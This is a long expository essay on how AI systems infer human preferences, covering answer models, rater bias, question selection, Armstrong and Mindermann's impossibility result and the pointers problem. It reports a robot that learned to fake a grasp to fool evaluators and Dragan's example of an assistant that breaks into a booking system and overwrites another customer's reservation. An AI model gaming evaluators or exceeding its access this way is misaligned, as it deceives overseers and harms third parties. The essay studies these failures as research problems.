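A person can pay full attention and still be wrong about what they are judging. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, discuss a robot hand that evaluators thought was grasping a ball when it was only between the ball and the camera. Because the evaluators approved of what looked like a grasp, the robot learned to fake one. Lang and Forré propose that the learner interpret feedback as being about the behaviour the evaluator believes took place, rather than what actually happened.

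Another of their cases is a programmer who approves code without noticing a security vulnerability. In an example with invented ratings, the programmer gives 5 to a working program because they missed its vulnerability, and −3 to a similar program because they spotted its vulnerability. A learner that takes both ratings at face value draws the dangerous conclusion that vulnerable code earns a good rating as long as the flaw is hard to see. A learner with a model of the programmer's beliefs treats the 5 as a rating of secure code and the −3 as a rating of insecure code. It concludes that a vulnerability lowers the rating by 8 points and that the first program also deserves −3. It infers this from what the programmer wanted and knew, even though they never gave that program a low rating.

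This works only because the programmer spotted one vulnerability. If they never notice any, none of their ratings depends on vulnerabilities, and every possible penalty for a vulnerability fits the ratings equally well. Lang and Forré analyse when such ambiguity remains. The learner also needs to know what the evaluator believed. They speculate that a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, might represent enough of the evaluator's view to stand in for it. An error about the evaluator's beliefs can do harm in either direction. For example, if the programmer saw the vulnerability but accepted it because the program would only run on a machine with no network connection, a learner that assumes they missed it will overrule a well-informed decision.

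People can also be wrong about their own tastes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer if it sees a person's choices but not how much the person enjoyed them. They give the example of a film service watching a user who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. A service that took the early choices at face value would conclude that the user liked everything.

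How much an observer can learn from a person's choices depends on how the person learns. If the person does nearly as well in the long run as if they had always chosen the best option, the observer can do almost as well as the person by naming whatever they chose last. But no method guarantees that the observer will learn how much better the best option is than the others. For example, someone who has settled on thrillers behaves the same way whether they quite like comedies or detest them.

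The observer can learn more from a person who never stops making mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider someone who follows the Boltzmann model using estimates of each option's value that gradually approach the truth. Such a person keeps picking comedies now and then, more often if comedies are nearly as good as thrillers. The observer can count how often the person picks each option and solve the Boltzmann formula for the rewards, up to a constant that doesn't affect the choices. The method needs the correct β, which the observer can't infer from choices alone.

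These mathematical results are about people who try the same options many times and experience the consequences each time. They apply better to film recommendations than to retirement, which the woman will probably plan only once. But they still affect how an assistant should interpret a change in her preference. If she prefers the job in March and the coast in June, the plain Boltzmann model gives both answers equal weight, which implies that she values the two plans about equally. If she spent a fortnight by the sea in May, the assistant should give her June answer more weight.

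### Ten people and one question

The choice of answer model can matter more than the answers. Suppose the assistant's developers think two retirement plans, A and B, are equally likely to be the better one for a client. They describe her to ten raters, show them both plans and ask which would suit her better. Eight pick plan B and two pick plan A.

If each rater is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, every vote for B multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.99/0.01 = 99 and every vote for A divides them by 99. Two of the votes for B cancel the two for A, which leaves six:

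99⁶ ≈ 9.4 × 10¹¹

The odds for B are about a trillion to one. If each rater is right only 60% of the time, each vote changes the odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5:

1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4, and 11.4 / 12.4 ≈ 0.92

So B is better with a probability of 0.92. Now suppose that plan B also has a cleaner layout, and the developers think there is a 30% chance that this influences all ten raters. If it does, each of them says B with probability 0.8, whichever plan is better. There are then three probabilities to compare for a particular run of eight votes for B and two for A:

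- B is better and the layout has no influence: 0.6⁸ × 0.4² ≈ 0.00269
- A is better and the layout has no influence: 0.4⁸ × 0.6² ≈ 0.00024
- The layout influences everyone: 0.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.00671, whichever plan is better

Weighting these by 70% and 30% gives

if B is better: 0.7 × 0.00269 + 0.3 × 0.00671 ≈ 0.00389

if A is better: 0.7 × 0.00024 + 0.3 × 0.00671 ≈ 0.00218

P(B is better) = 0.00389 / (0.00389 + 0.00218) ≈ 0.64

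The same eight votes now support only a moderate lean towards B instead of near certainty. They are also evidence about the layout, because raters who are right 60% of the time would seldom agree so strongly without some common influence. The probability that the layout affected them rises from 30% to 66%. If an eleventh rater also voted for B, the probability that B is better would fall slightly, to 0.62, because the extra vote is stronger evidence that the layout affected the raters than that B is better. If eight of the original ten had voted for A, even though the layout favours B, the probability that A is better would still have been 0.92.

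The contrast is greater with a larger panel. If 80 of 100 raters pick B, the developers who assume independent raters with 60% accuracy get odds of about 37 billion to one. Those who allow for the layout stay at almost exactly 50%, because its shared influence would produce about 80 votes for B and accurate voting only about 60. A 60-to-40 vote would make them more than 99.9% sure of B, even though the majority is smaller. The results are this extreme because both groups treat 60% and 0.8 as known exactly. Developers who thought the raters might be 80% accurate would find the 80 votes much harder to interpret.

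*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives reasons to expect shared errors in practice. Raters who work under the same conditions and see the same material can drift in the same direction, particularly on prompts where their state of mind affects their judgement. *JABER* (2026) describes a quality-control method similar to the developers' approach in the example. It jointly estimates whether a label is correct and whether the judges share a bias, so when two judges in a row approve a label, both explanations remain possible.

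### What a question is worth

To choose its next question, the assistant has to work out how much information each one is expected to provide. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, write this as a difference between two uncertainties:

expected information = H(answer) − average of H(answer, once the preference is known)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. For a question with two possible answers, one of which has probability p,

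H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.47 bits when p is 0.9, and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term in the formula measures how unsure the assistant is about what the woman will say. The second measures how unsure it would still be if it knew what she wanted, and that remaining uncertainty comes from noise in her answers.

On the bad evening, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75 to her typing "the coast", so its uncertainty about her answer is H(0.75) = 0.81 bits. If her preference were known, the remaining uncertainty would be H(0.9) = 0.47 bits if she preferred the coast and H(0.6) = 0.97 bits if she preferred the job, an average of 0.72. Her answer therefore gives, on average, 0.81 − 0.72 = 0.09 bits of information about her preference, which is the figure given earlier for this question.

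Suppose she has no idea how to compare the plans, so she answers by tossing a coin. The assistant cannot predict her reply, so the first term is 1 bit. Knowing her preference would not improve the prediction, so the second term is also 1 bit and the question has no value. A learner that always asks the question with the least predictable answer would rate this one the best available. If it included the second term and had an accurate answer model, it would never ask this question, and so would avoid the loop in which hard questions take over.

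Between these extremes, the information in each answer falls quickly as attention drops. Xing shows that when attention is low, it is proportional to the square of the attention multiplier. Suppose the assistant wants to know which of two plans is better when their values differ by 1, with at most a 5% chance of error. Xing's lower bound is 4 answers if people give the question their full attention and 325 if their attention multiplier is 0.1. Helping people see the difference between the plans is therefore much better than asking them repeatedly.

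The same applies to the ten raters. After eight of them have voted for B, asking one more rater the same question gives about 0.004 bits of information. If the developers first put both plans in the same plain layout, and this removes the shared influence, an eleventh rater with 60% accuracy gives about 0.027 bits, about seven times as much.

Questions also differ in how long they take to answer. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues divide each question's expected information by its expected answering time and pick the question with the highest rate. Their task was to teach a classifier which words are positive, using simulated annotators based on real people's ratings and answering times. Reaching 75% accuracy took about 95 minutes with single labels (1,310 at 4.4 seconds each), 55 minutes with rankings of four words (191 at 17.3 seconds each), and 51 minutes when the annotator picked and labelled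 one word out of four (468 rounds at 6.5 seconds each). Rankings carried the most information per question, but they took so long to answer that picking one word was slightly faster overall. The simulated annotators made independent errors, so these savings may not carry over to questions on which people share a bias.

An assistant can also learn more from a question by telling people what to pay attention to. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied a robot arm that learns from demonstrations and then asks people to choose between two movements. Someone showing it how to carry a cup of coffee may keep the cup upright but forget about its distance from a bystander. Their answer model gives each feature of a movement its own β, which is zero if the person is ignoring that feature. The robot therefore learns nothing from a choice between two movements that differ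 only in ignored features. It discards what the demonstrations seemed to show about neglected features, then asks about those features and tells the person to concentrate on them.

In simulations, discarding the misleading evidence raised the quality of the robot's choices by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard active learning. In a study with 12 people, this step and the instruction to concentrate on particular features each improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together. The study was easier than real use would be, because the researchers told participants what mattered and gave the robot a correct list of the neglected features.

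The instruction had a drawback. In simulations with a single neglected feature, the robot's performance rose at first and then declined, because the answers didn't show how to weigh that feature against the others. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the feature, and another preferred to balance all the features. If the assistant asks the woman to think only about how often she would see her friends, it will get a clearer answer about her friends, but it will still need to find out how much income she would give up to be near them.

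## What answers alone cannot reveal

Every answer model described so far requires information that the answers do not supply. The Boltzmann model needs the right β, the developers with ten raters needed a probability that the layout had influenced them all, and Xing proved that choices alone cannot separate people's values from their attention. Stuart Armstrong, whose later research agenda Steiner criticised, and Sören Mindermann studied whether an assistant could use a person's answers to learn both what she wants and how she errs. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) concludes that it cannot, unless the designer adds assumptions that no observation can supply.

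### A goal and a way of pursuing it

Armstrong and Mindermann split the explanation of a person's behaviour into two parts. The reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p takes a reward function and turns it into a policy, which is a complete list of what the person would do in every situation. All of the person's skill, haste, forgetfulness and bias belongs to the planner. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's actual policy π if

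p(R) = π

They also assume that the observer already knows π perfectly. It can predict everything the woman will ever say or do, so it can learn nothing more by watching or questioning her. Its only remaining task is to divide π into a planner and a reward function.

It cannot do this uniquely, because a planner that ignores its input and always produces π can be paired with any reward function. Every reward function is therefore compatible with everything the woman says.

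A planner that ignores its input is a strange object, but some of the rival explanations are better built. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats a reward function as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

If p is fully rational, −p always picks the worst option by its own standard. So a woman who wants the coast and plans well behaves exactly like a woman who dreads the coast and plans as badly as possible. Both would give the same answer to any question the assistant asked, including "Do you like the sea?" and "Are you any good at getting what you want?"

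| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its input and produces π | 0 for everything | She wants nothing, and her answers are reflexes |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does at each moment and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always does it |
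| The intended p | The intended R | She wants company and control over her time, and judges badly when tired |
| −p | −R | She wants solitude and a strict boss, and comes closer to getting them only when tired |

Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. One is harmless, because doubling a reward function or adding a constant to it doesn't change which action is best. The other can arise when an observer has watched someone in too few situations to tell which of several reward functions fits, and watching them in more situations resolves it. The ambiguity in the table arises when the observer allows that the person may be irrational, and watching more situations need not reduce it.

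The resulting loss can be large. Suppose the assistant has to choose for the woman, and either the coast is worth 1 to her and the job −1, or the other way round. The wrong choice leaves her 2 worse off than the right one. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1 in both cases, and any other way of choosing has a higher expected loss in one of them. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general theorem of this kind. Whatever an observer does without assumptions about the planner, some compatible reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

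### Why simplicity does not pick the right pair

Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, usually rules out results like this. To test whether it does so here, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them.

Suppose the shortest program that produces the woman's policy is a million bits long. Any compatible pair can be turned into such a program by adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, which might take 100 bits, so no compatible pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits. But any of the first three pairs in the table can be built by wrapping the policy program in a few lines of code, perhaps 200 bits. Those pairs are therefore at most 300 bits longer than the shortest possible compatible pair.

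The intended pair is probably much longer, because it contains information that is not in the policy, such as the size of each of her biases. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner has to include such differences. Deciding what counts as a bias also requires choices that people make differently. American and Indian observers explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and one person's assessment of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann support this part of the argument with examples but do not prove it.

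The result for the opposite pair in the last row does not depend on the conjecture. Two minus signs turn (p, R) into (−p, −R) and two more turn it back, so the two programs have nearly the same length. Which one is slightly shorter depends on the programming language. This half of the result is more troubling because a designer could exclude the first three pairs by hand, since they look so peculiar, but the opposite pair is as detailed as the intended one, predicts her answers equally well and recommends the reverse of everything she wants.

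Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could invent a programming language in which the intended pair is written as a single character, but this would only move the assumption into the language. They also consider penalising programs for long running times, which does not help, and requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This requirement excludes the first three pairs but admits others that divide the behaviour between planner and reward just as arbitrarily.

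People nevertheless judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share what they call normative assumptions about which goals, and which ways of pursuing them, are reasonable. Such an assumption can be modest. For example, if the designer stipulates that the woman usually picks the plan she prefers when she is rested and has both budgets in front of her, the opposite pair is ruled out. But her answers cannot confirm the stipulation, because the opposite pair predicts the same answers.

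### A complete record of what someone would do

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion without the mathematics. In what he called the easy goal inference problem, an observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He thought the problem was still wide open, even though it removes all limits on data and computation.

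Christiano's explanation is that accuracy, the usual measure of a good model in machine learning, does not distinguish the woman's mistakes from the rest of her behaviour. A perfectly accurate model of her would only let the assistant do what she would do, bad evenings included. To improve on her decisions, it also needs a model of her errors, which in his words "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". He doubted that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of their goals would be any easier than describing human behaviour completely.

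He still thought goal inference could be useful in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He expected it to fail in designing a city, running a company or setting policy. Choosing between the monthly and the yearly pension is similar to the driving task, while choosing between the coast and the job is closer to designing a city.

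### What a wrong answer model costs

If an answer model has to rest on assumptions, some of them will be wrong, and a designer needs to know how much harm the wrong ones do. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared two learners that inferred rewards from simulated people with known biases. One had the correct model of each person's bias, and the other always assumed the Boltzmann model. Wrongly assuming the Boltzmann model harmed reward inference far more than the biases did. With a correct model, some biases made the reward easier to infer, which fits the earlier observation that a person who sometimes makes mistakes reveals how close the options are in value.

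One of their cases is a shortsighted person in a grid with rewards at the top and the bottom. The person looks at most four steps ahead, so they see only the bottom reward and walk towards it. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model infers that the bottom reward cannot be much smaller than the top one. An assistant could make the same mistake about a woman who keeps her job because she has never thought past next year.

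Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in a model of human behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They measure the model's error by its divergence from the person's actual behaviour. This is the average, over the person's actions, of the logarithm of each action's true probability divided by the probability the model gives it. Suppose that, on a bad evening, a woman who prefers the job types "the coast" 60% of the time. A model that predicts 90% has a divergence of 0.31, and one that predicts 65% has a divergence of 0.005.

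In the worst case, even a tiny divergence can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Suppose the assistant asks what monthly income the woman would need at the coast, and she names a sum to the penny. She answers almost exactly as the model predicts, with one quirk. If living near her friends matters to her above all else, she is far more likely to name that exact sum than the model predicts. The quirk affects so narrow a range of answers that it barely changes the divergence, but the assistant's only observation falls within that range. The assistant can then wrongly conclude that friends hardly matter to her. Hong and colleagues prove that, for any set of observations and any divergence above zero, some quirk of this kind makes the squared error in the inferred reward more than half of the largest possible. Their proof assumes answers on a continuous scale, so it does not directly cover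 a choice between two plans. It also requires the quirk to affect exactly the answers in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice.

Their more hopeful result rests on a condition about how behaviour responds to reward. Roughly, once someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never leads them to choose vanilla. More precisely, as one varies the assumed reward, the log-probability of any action must curve downwards at a rate of at least some positive number c. The result is then

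expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

Reducing a model's divergence to a tenth therefore reduces the bound on the squared error to a tenth, and the bound on the error itself to about a third. The condition does not always hold, and Hong and colleagues construct a simple navigation task that violates it. They warn that a designer who relies on the bound when the condition fails could unknowingly infer something catastrophically wrong.

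The bound can also be very loose. For shortsightedness, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence using the gap between the true and assumed discount factors. A discount factor is the weight a person gives to a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, a true factor of 0.8 and an assumed factor of 0.9, their formula gives a bound of 20, more than sixty times the divergence of the model that confused 60% with 90%. The theory therefore supports the general claim that better models lead to better rewards, but a designer could seldom use it to certify a particular model.

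Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging than this calculation. In three small grids, a simulated person could head for a distant goal or stop at a nearer one, with traps on the way and a 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction. They made the person overconfident or shortsighted to various degrees, and the error in the inferred reward grew at most in proportion to the divergence. They found the same in Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft, when the simulated player misjudged the engine's power or was still learning. They also recorded ten people playing the game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers blended more of this human behaviour into the learner's model, its estimate of where the players were trying to land steadily improved.

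In that last experiment, the researchers knew the goal that had to be inferred, which was a single number, the position of the landing pad. A designer who asks a woman about her retirement doesn't know what she really wants, and so can't use the divergence to tell whether one model of her is better than another. The divergence compares what she does, given what she really wants, with what the model predicts for someone who wants that, so nobody can compute it without knowing what she wants. The designer can measure how well the model predicts her answers, but the opposite pair would pass that test perfectly. Hong and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the data single out one reward function, so their result does not conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's.

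In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations of several similar tasks. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's team concluded this is difficult without prior knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in starting with a noisily rational planner and adapting it to fit a systematically irrational person. The starting point serves as the normative assumption, because the learner looks for planners near rationality and never reaches anti-rational ones. Lang and Forré's account of evaluators' beliefs and Xing's attention multiplier are more recent ways to supply prior knowledge, and both depend on evidence other than people's choices.

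A system that stays uncertain about the reward still needs such knowledge. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk she gave while working on AI safety at Google DeepMind, Dragan (2024) describes a user who asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant breaks into the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees the booking and approves. Dragan recommends that a system keep a range of possible reward functions instead of settling on one, since this protects it from coincidences in the data, such as an apparent taste for emojis. But she adds that the system will still draw bad conclusions if the feedback is systematically biased, as it would be from users who don't know about the break-in.

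### Evidence from inside the person

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns behaviour, so a designer can escape it by using other evidence. They give the example of a poker hand in which two exactly opposite goals lead to the same move. Alice holds two kings and can make a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, but Alice stays in the hand. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably doesn't hold both tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand.

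But the procedures in her head would differ. In one, she estimates her chances from the cards and stays in if they are above 50%, while in the other she estimates them from Bob's behaviour and stays in if they are below 50%. An observer who could read the procedure could tell which one she was using, as long as the parts labelled "cards" and "Bob's behaviour" stood for those things. Watching Alice in other games would also help in practice, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people who interpret each other this way already use many normative assumptions.

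Armstrong's research agenda builds on this idea. Its basic unit is a partial preference, which compares two situations that differ in only one respect, within the mental model the person is using at the time. For example, the woman may picture herself in a house at the coast and prefer having a friend at the door to having no visitor. Tying the preference to her mental model lets the AI separate what she wants from what she believes. If she wants to move because she thinks her friends will follow, and they won't, the AI should record a preference for being near her friends but none for the coast itself.

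The AI then has to combine millions of partial preferences, many of which conflict. Armstrong starts with a standard way of combining them and lets the person's meta-preferences change it. For example, the woman might say that wishes she has only when exhausted should count for less, and the assistant would lower their weight. Meta-preferences can also conflict, as when someone wants a simple moral code but also wants to lose nothing of value. Armstrong therefore aims for an adequate result and distrusts elegant formulas, which might be elegant only because they leave out things people care about. He put the chance that this approach leads to safe AI at somewhat over 10%.

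In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Steiner doubted that people's meta-preferences could be relied on for this, because "humans often say things about meta-reasoning that would be disastrous if implemented". Suppose the woman says that a sensible person makes up her mind once and sticks to it. This is harmless as a remark about dithering, but an AI that took it as an instruction for processing her preferences would keep whatever she said that evening and discard everything she said later. Steiner accepted that Armstrong's scheme needs such instructions, but only because it lacks an overall model of the person. He also wondered how much of the difficulty was hidden in the first step, since an AI that can find the mental model behind a remark already understands people very well.

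### No feedback beyond doubt

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, agrees that statements at the higher levels are unreliable, and concludes that an AI should be able to doubt and correct them too. Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, who wrote an academic-style peer review of his agenda, start with his main example, language learning. Nobody can state all the rules of English, the rules people do state have exceptions, and native speakers make mistakes, yet children learn it without a perfect standard to compare themselves with. The reviewers thought the example too simple, because a journalist and a novelist follow different norms and no single ideal of good English covers both. Preferences may well lack a single ideal too, but Demski's argument depends only on people being able to learn from guidance that is partly wrong.

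Demski's *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* sets out what an AI would need in order to learn this way. People should be able to give uncertain feedback. The woman could answer "the coast, but I'm only 70% sure", and the assistant would use the figure. People can also be systematically wrong, so the AI should be able to reinterpret their feedback. If the assistant learns in June that she praises the coast whenever work has gone badly, it should reconsider what it concluded from her answers in March.

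Demski also wants people to be able to criticise how a system reasons as well as what it concludes. The woman may read that the assistant recommends the coast because it attributed everything she said about her friends to politeness. She can tell it not to reason like that, even if she doesn't know whether the coast is the wrong choice. She should be able to criticise every part of the reasoning, including the part that handles criticism.

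An assistant that uses Bayes' rule in its ordinary form has difficulty learning from a person's objection to how it explains her behaviour. Suppose it has three explanations. Two dismiss what she says about other people as politeness, and the assistant gives each a probability of 30%. The third treats what she says as sincere and has 40%. If she rejects one of the dismissive explanations, Bayes' rule divides its 30% between the other two in proportion to their probabilities. The remaining dismissive explanation rises to 43%, although her objection applies equally to it. To learn from her objection, the assistant needs beliefs about which kinds of explanation are bad. A designer could add a second level that learns these from her objections, but then she would have no way to criticise the second level.

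Demski has no finished solution. He tried a design in which the system selects its goals, its safe options and its degree of caution by one repeated procedure, so that no part has permanent authority over the others. He judged that this design did not let the system really reinterpret feedback, because it never revisited the adjustments it had made in response to earlier feedback. He suspects that each requirement might be easy to meet separately but that meeting them all together is hard.

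### Treating an answer as a message

Demski's requirements leave open how an AI should interpret an answer. John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, proposes in *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* that the AI should assume people choose their words to tell it something.

He illustrates the idea with a game. Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and wants Bob to know which. She can send one of three messages: "My object is round", "My object is red" or "This is not a pipe". If she sends "My object is red" and Bob takes it literally, the triangle and the circle remain equally likely. But if she had the circle, she could have sent "My object is round", which fits only the circle, so Bob infers that she has the triangle. Since both red objects now have their own message, "This is not a pipe" must mean the blue square, though its literal meaning has nothing to do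 with colour or shape.

The same reasoning lets the AI learn more from the woman's answers. If she types "I could live with the coast", her words literally favour the coast, but someone who longed for it would have put it more strongly. Wentworth's AI would infer what someone like her would want it to conclude from those words, given the other words she could have used. Because people communicate imperfectly, this calculation has to include a rough model of how she thinks the AI will understand her. A better initial model could let the system recover from larger errors.

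The communication prior supplies an assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be missing. In the opposite pair, the woman's planner works against her, so her answers would steer the assistant away from what she wants. An assistant rules out that pair if it assumes she is trying to be understood, with some success. This assumption is plausible for a conversation. It fits much less well when she has no settled view to communicate, or when an option's position on the screen sways her without her noticing, because her words then express her intention faithfully but still mislead the assistant.

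Demski objected that the proposal builds one theory of communication into the AI, which might never get beyond it. He would prefer to teach a system about communication as one lesson among many. Wentworth had suggested that the AI might find errors in that theory by treating its own program as a message too, since its designers also chose it to convey what they wanted. Demski thought that would be very hard. Wentworth largely agreed, and added that there was almost no theory of how an AI could move past its first model of communication.

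### Where reinterpretation stops

If the assistant may reinterpret any answer, including her answers about how to interpret answers, something else has to fix the interpretation. A small calculation shows what does. Suppose the assistant considers two ways in which the woman might answer. If she is a straight reporter, she names the plan she prefers nine times in ten. If she is a reversed reporter, she names the other plan nine times in ten. The assistant is undecided between the plans and 95% sure that she is straight. When she types "the coast", the probability that she prefers it becomes

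0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

If she keeps answering that she wants the coast on many separate days, the probability that she does climbs to 95% but no higher. Two explanations remain: she is a straight reporter who wants the coast, or a reversed reporter who wants the job. She would give the same answers in either case. Asking whether she says what she means does not help, because a reversed reporter also says yes. If the assistant had started with a 50% probability that she was a straight reporter, it could not have learned which plan she wanted from any number of answers.

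The designers' 95% figure determines how the assistant interprets her. They could let the assistant learn that figure too, but it would then need a prior over how to learn it. In their review of Demski's agenda, Jérémy and his co-reviewers discuss the ways he considers ending this regress. Learning a translation from what people say into what they mean only restates the problem, since the system has no trustworthy examples to learn from. The system could apply one principle at every level, such as a preference for simple explanations, but nothing would correct it if it misapplied that principle. Or a single level could accept criticism of itself. The reviewers say this would stop the regress, but the outcome would depend heavily on where the system started, and two such systems might never agree. They found none of these options satisfying, but thought that acceptable for an agenda meant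 to describe open problems.

Commenting on Demski's agenda in a newsletter on alignment research, Rohin Shah questioned whether an AI needs to learn at every level. He argued that a way of interpreting feedback can miss some things and still produce good outcomes. He thought this especially likely one level up, where an AI with a tolerable idea of what it means to be helpful will probably interpret people's instructions well enough, even if that idea is imperfect. He suspected that the Boltzmann model is popular more because it treats feedback as uncertain than because of its theoretical justifications, and that treating feedback as uncertain may often be enough. He also doubted that people can give useful feedback at ever higher levels, because when they think in the abstract they miss things that would be obvious to them in a concrete case.

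That last doubt supports Steiner, and together they make a good case against relying on long chains of meta-preferences. The woman knows far more about whether a particular week at the coast went well than about how an AI should weigh her moods against her principles. An assistant would learn more by asking her about a concrete consequence of a rule, such as a plan she can never revise because she once praised consistency.

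Shah's main argument is harder to assess. Hong and colleagues' experiments support it, since nearly correct models led to nearly correct rewards. Demski would reply that an AI that searches hard for the best-scoring plan can exploit a small error in how it interprets feedback, just as it can exploit one in the reward itself. Nobody has measured how accurate the model must be, and the answer probably depends on how much the AI can do before someone checks it.

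An assistant can also interpret someone well in most respects but fail in the one that matters most. Suppose the woman reads the plan and types, "You've misunderstood me." The assistant may interpret her well on pensions, houses and friends, but have learned that she complains when she is tired, and so discount this complaint as it discounted her praise of the coast. It would then keep its mistaken interpretation and the plan based on it. If the designers make sure that the assistant treats "You've misunderstood me" as a reason to reconsider, they can more safely accept a rough first interpretation of everything else she says.

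## Finding preferences inside a learned world model

In every calculation so far, the planning assistant's world model had a variable for what the woman wants, because the designers put one there. Developers of large AI systems instead train a neural network to predict text, images or the results of actions, and the training adjusts billions of numbers until the predictions are good. The network may contain a lot of information about what the woman wants, but nobody has labelled any part of it "preference", and it may have no separate part that represents her preferences.

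### The level at which people want things

People usually predict what someone will do by attributing beliefs and desires to her, rather than by calculating how her atoms will move. They expect her to do whatever would satisfy her desires if her beliefs were true. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. In *The Artificial Intentional Stance*, Steiner argues that an AI has to copy this way of thinking before it can learn what anyone wants, and that training it to predict well will not be enough.

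Training for accuracy rewards any detail that improves the prediction. An assistant trained only to predict the next words a woman types would do better if it modelled her blood sugar, her phone's autocorrect and the adverts she saw at lunch. With unlimited computing power, it would do better still by modelling her body down to the molecules. But she wants things like friends, houses and free afternoons, which lie at a middle level of abstraction that the most accurate model may not need.

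The commenter who argued with Steiner in 2019 said that knowing about the lower levels should help an AI understand people. This is right for the answer model, since an assistant that knows she skipped dinner can make better sense of a short-tempered reply. But, as Christiano warned about accurate models in general, this knowledge doesn't identify which of the causes of her reply was her preference. Her empty stomach, her memories of the sea and the autocorrect may all have contributed to the words "the coast".

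Designers might try to fix this by taking a physical model of the world and adding a rule that people are special objects with desires. Steiner's example is someone who wants to eat a strawberry. To understand that desire, the AI also needs to think of eating and strawberries the way people do, with eating as something a person can do and a strawberry as something a person can pick or buy. He calls the intentional stance "sort of infectious" because the AI needs a second description of the whole world, in terms of what the world offers the person.

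The rule would also have to specify which part of the world counts as the person. Steiner considers an AI that plays an assistance game, a formal setting in which an AI and a person share one goal that only the person knows. The AI assumes that its input comes from an agent, but it comes from the entire universe. If the AI can model only part of the universe, the part it treats as its partner isn't guaranteed to be the person. It might be the person plus their phone's autocorrect, and the AI would then try to satisfy both.

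Steiner also doubts that limiting the AI's memory or computing time would solve the problem. Such a limit might favour the intentional stance, which is a very efficient way to predict people. But the psychological theories people use have changed over the centuries, so efficiency alone doesn't single one out, and an AI might arrive at an efficient theory of people that no person would recognise. He concludes that the AI needs information from people about how people think of people.

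He was writing when GPT-2 was a current language model, and his argument is weaker for systems that learn mainly from text. People write about each other's wants constantly, so training a network to predict their writing strongly favours representing wants at the right level. But such a network learns to predict what people say, which may be false.

### Caring about more than the evidence

Wentworth describes the resulting difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. Suppose an AI tries to learn what he wants by showing him snapshots of two possible worlds and asking him to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. The snapshots don't show it, so he ranks the worlds about equally, although he would much prefer the one without the genocide.

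He cares about something that he doesn't observe. Statisticians call this a latent variable, a quantity that a model uses to explain the data but that isn't in the data itself. The woman's preferences also depend on latent variables. If she wants friends at the coast who are glad to see her, a photograph of smiling guests is only evidence that they are glad. An assistant that searches for the plan she would rank highest will find plans that look good to her. *The Pointers Problem Distilled* points out that such an AI would accept suffering as long as the person judging couldn't see it.

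To do better, the assistant has to find what in its world model corresponds to the thing she cares about. There may be no exact counterpart. She may want to live in the village where she feels her late father's spirit, while the assistant's world model contains no spirits, only her memories of him and the places that bring them back. She may also not have worked out what she thinks. For example, she may have no opinion on whether a friend who visits out of duty counts as company until someone asks. The assistant then has to decide how she would extend her idea of company, which neither her answers so far nor the facts about her friends will determine.

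### A network that predicts the answer

A developer could train the AI to report on these hidden things by adding a small network that reads the world model and answers questions such as "Will her friends be glad to see her?" The network would be trained on cases where people know the answer. Researchers who study eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, have identified a way this could go wrong. The network could become a human simulator, which works out what evidence a person would see and predicts what that person would say, instead of learning to translate what the world model contains into an answer.

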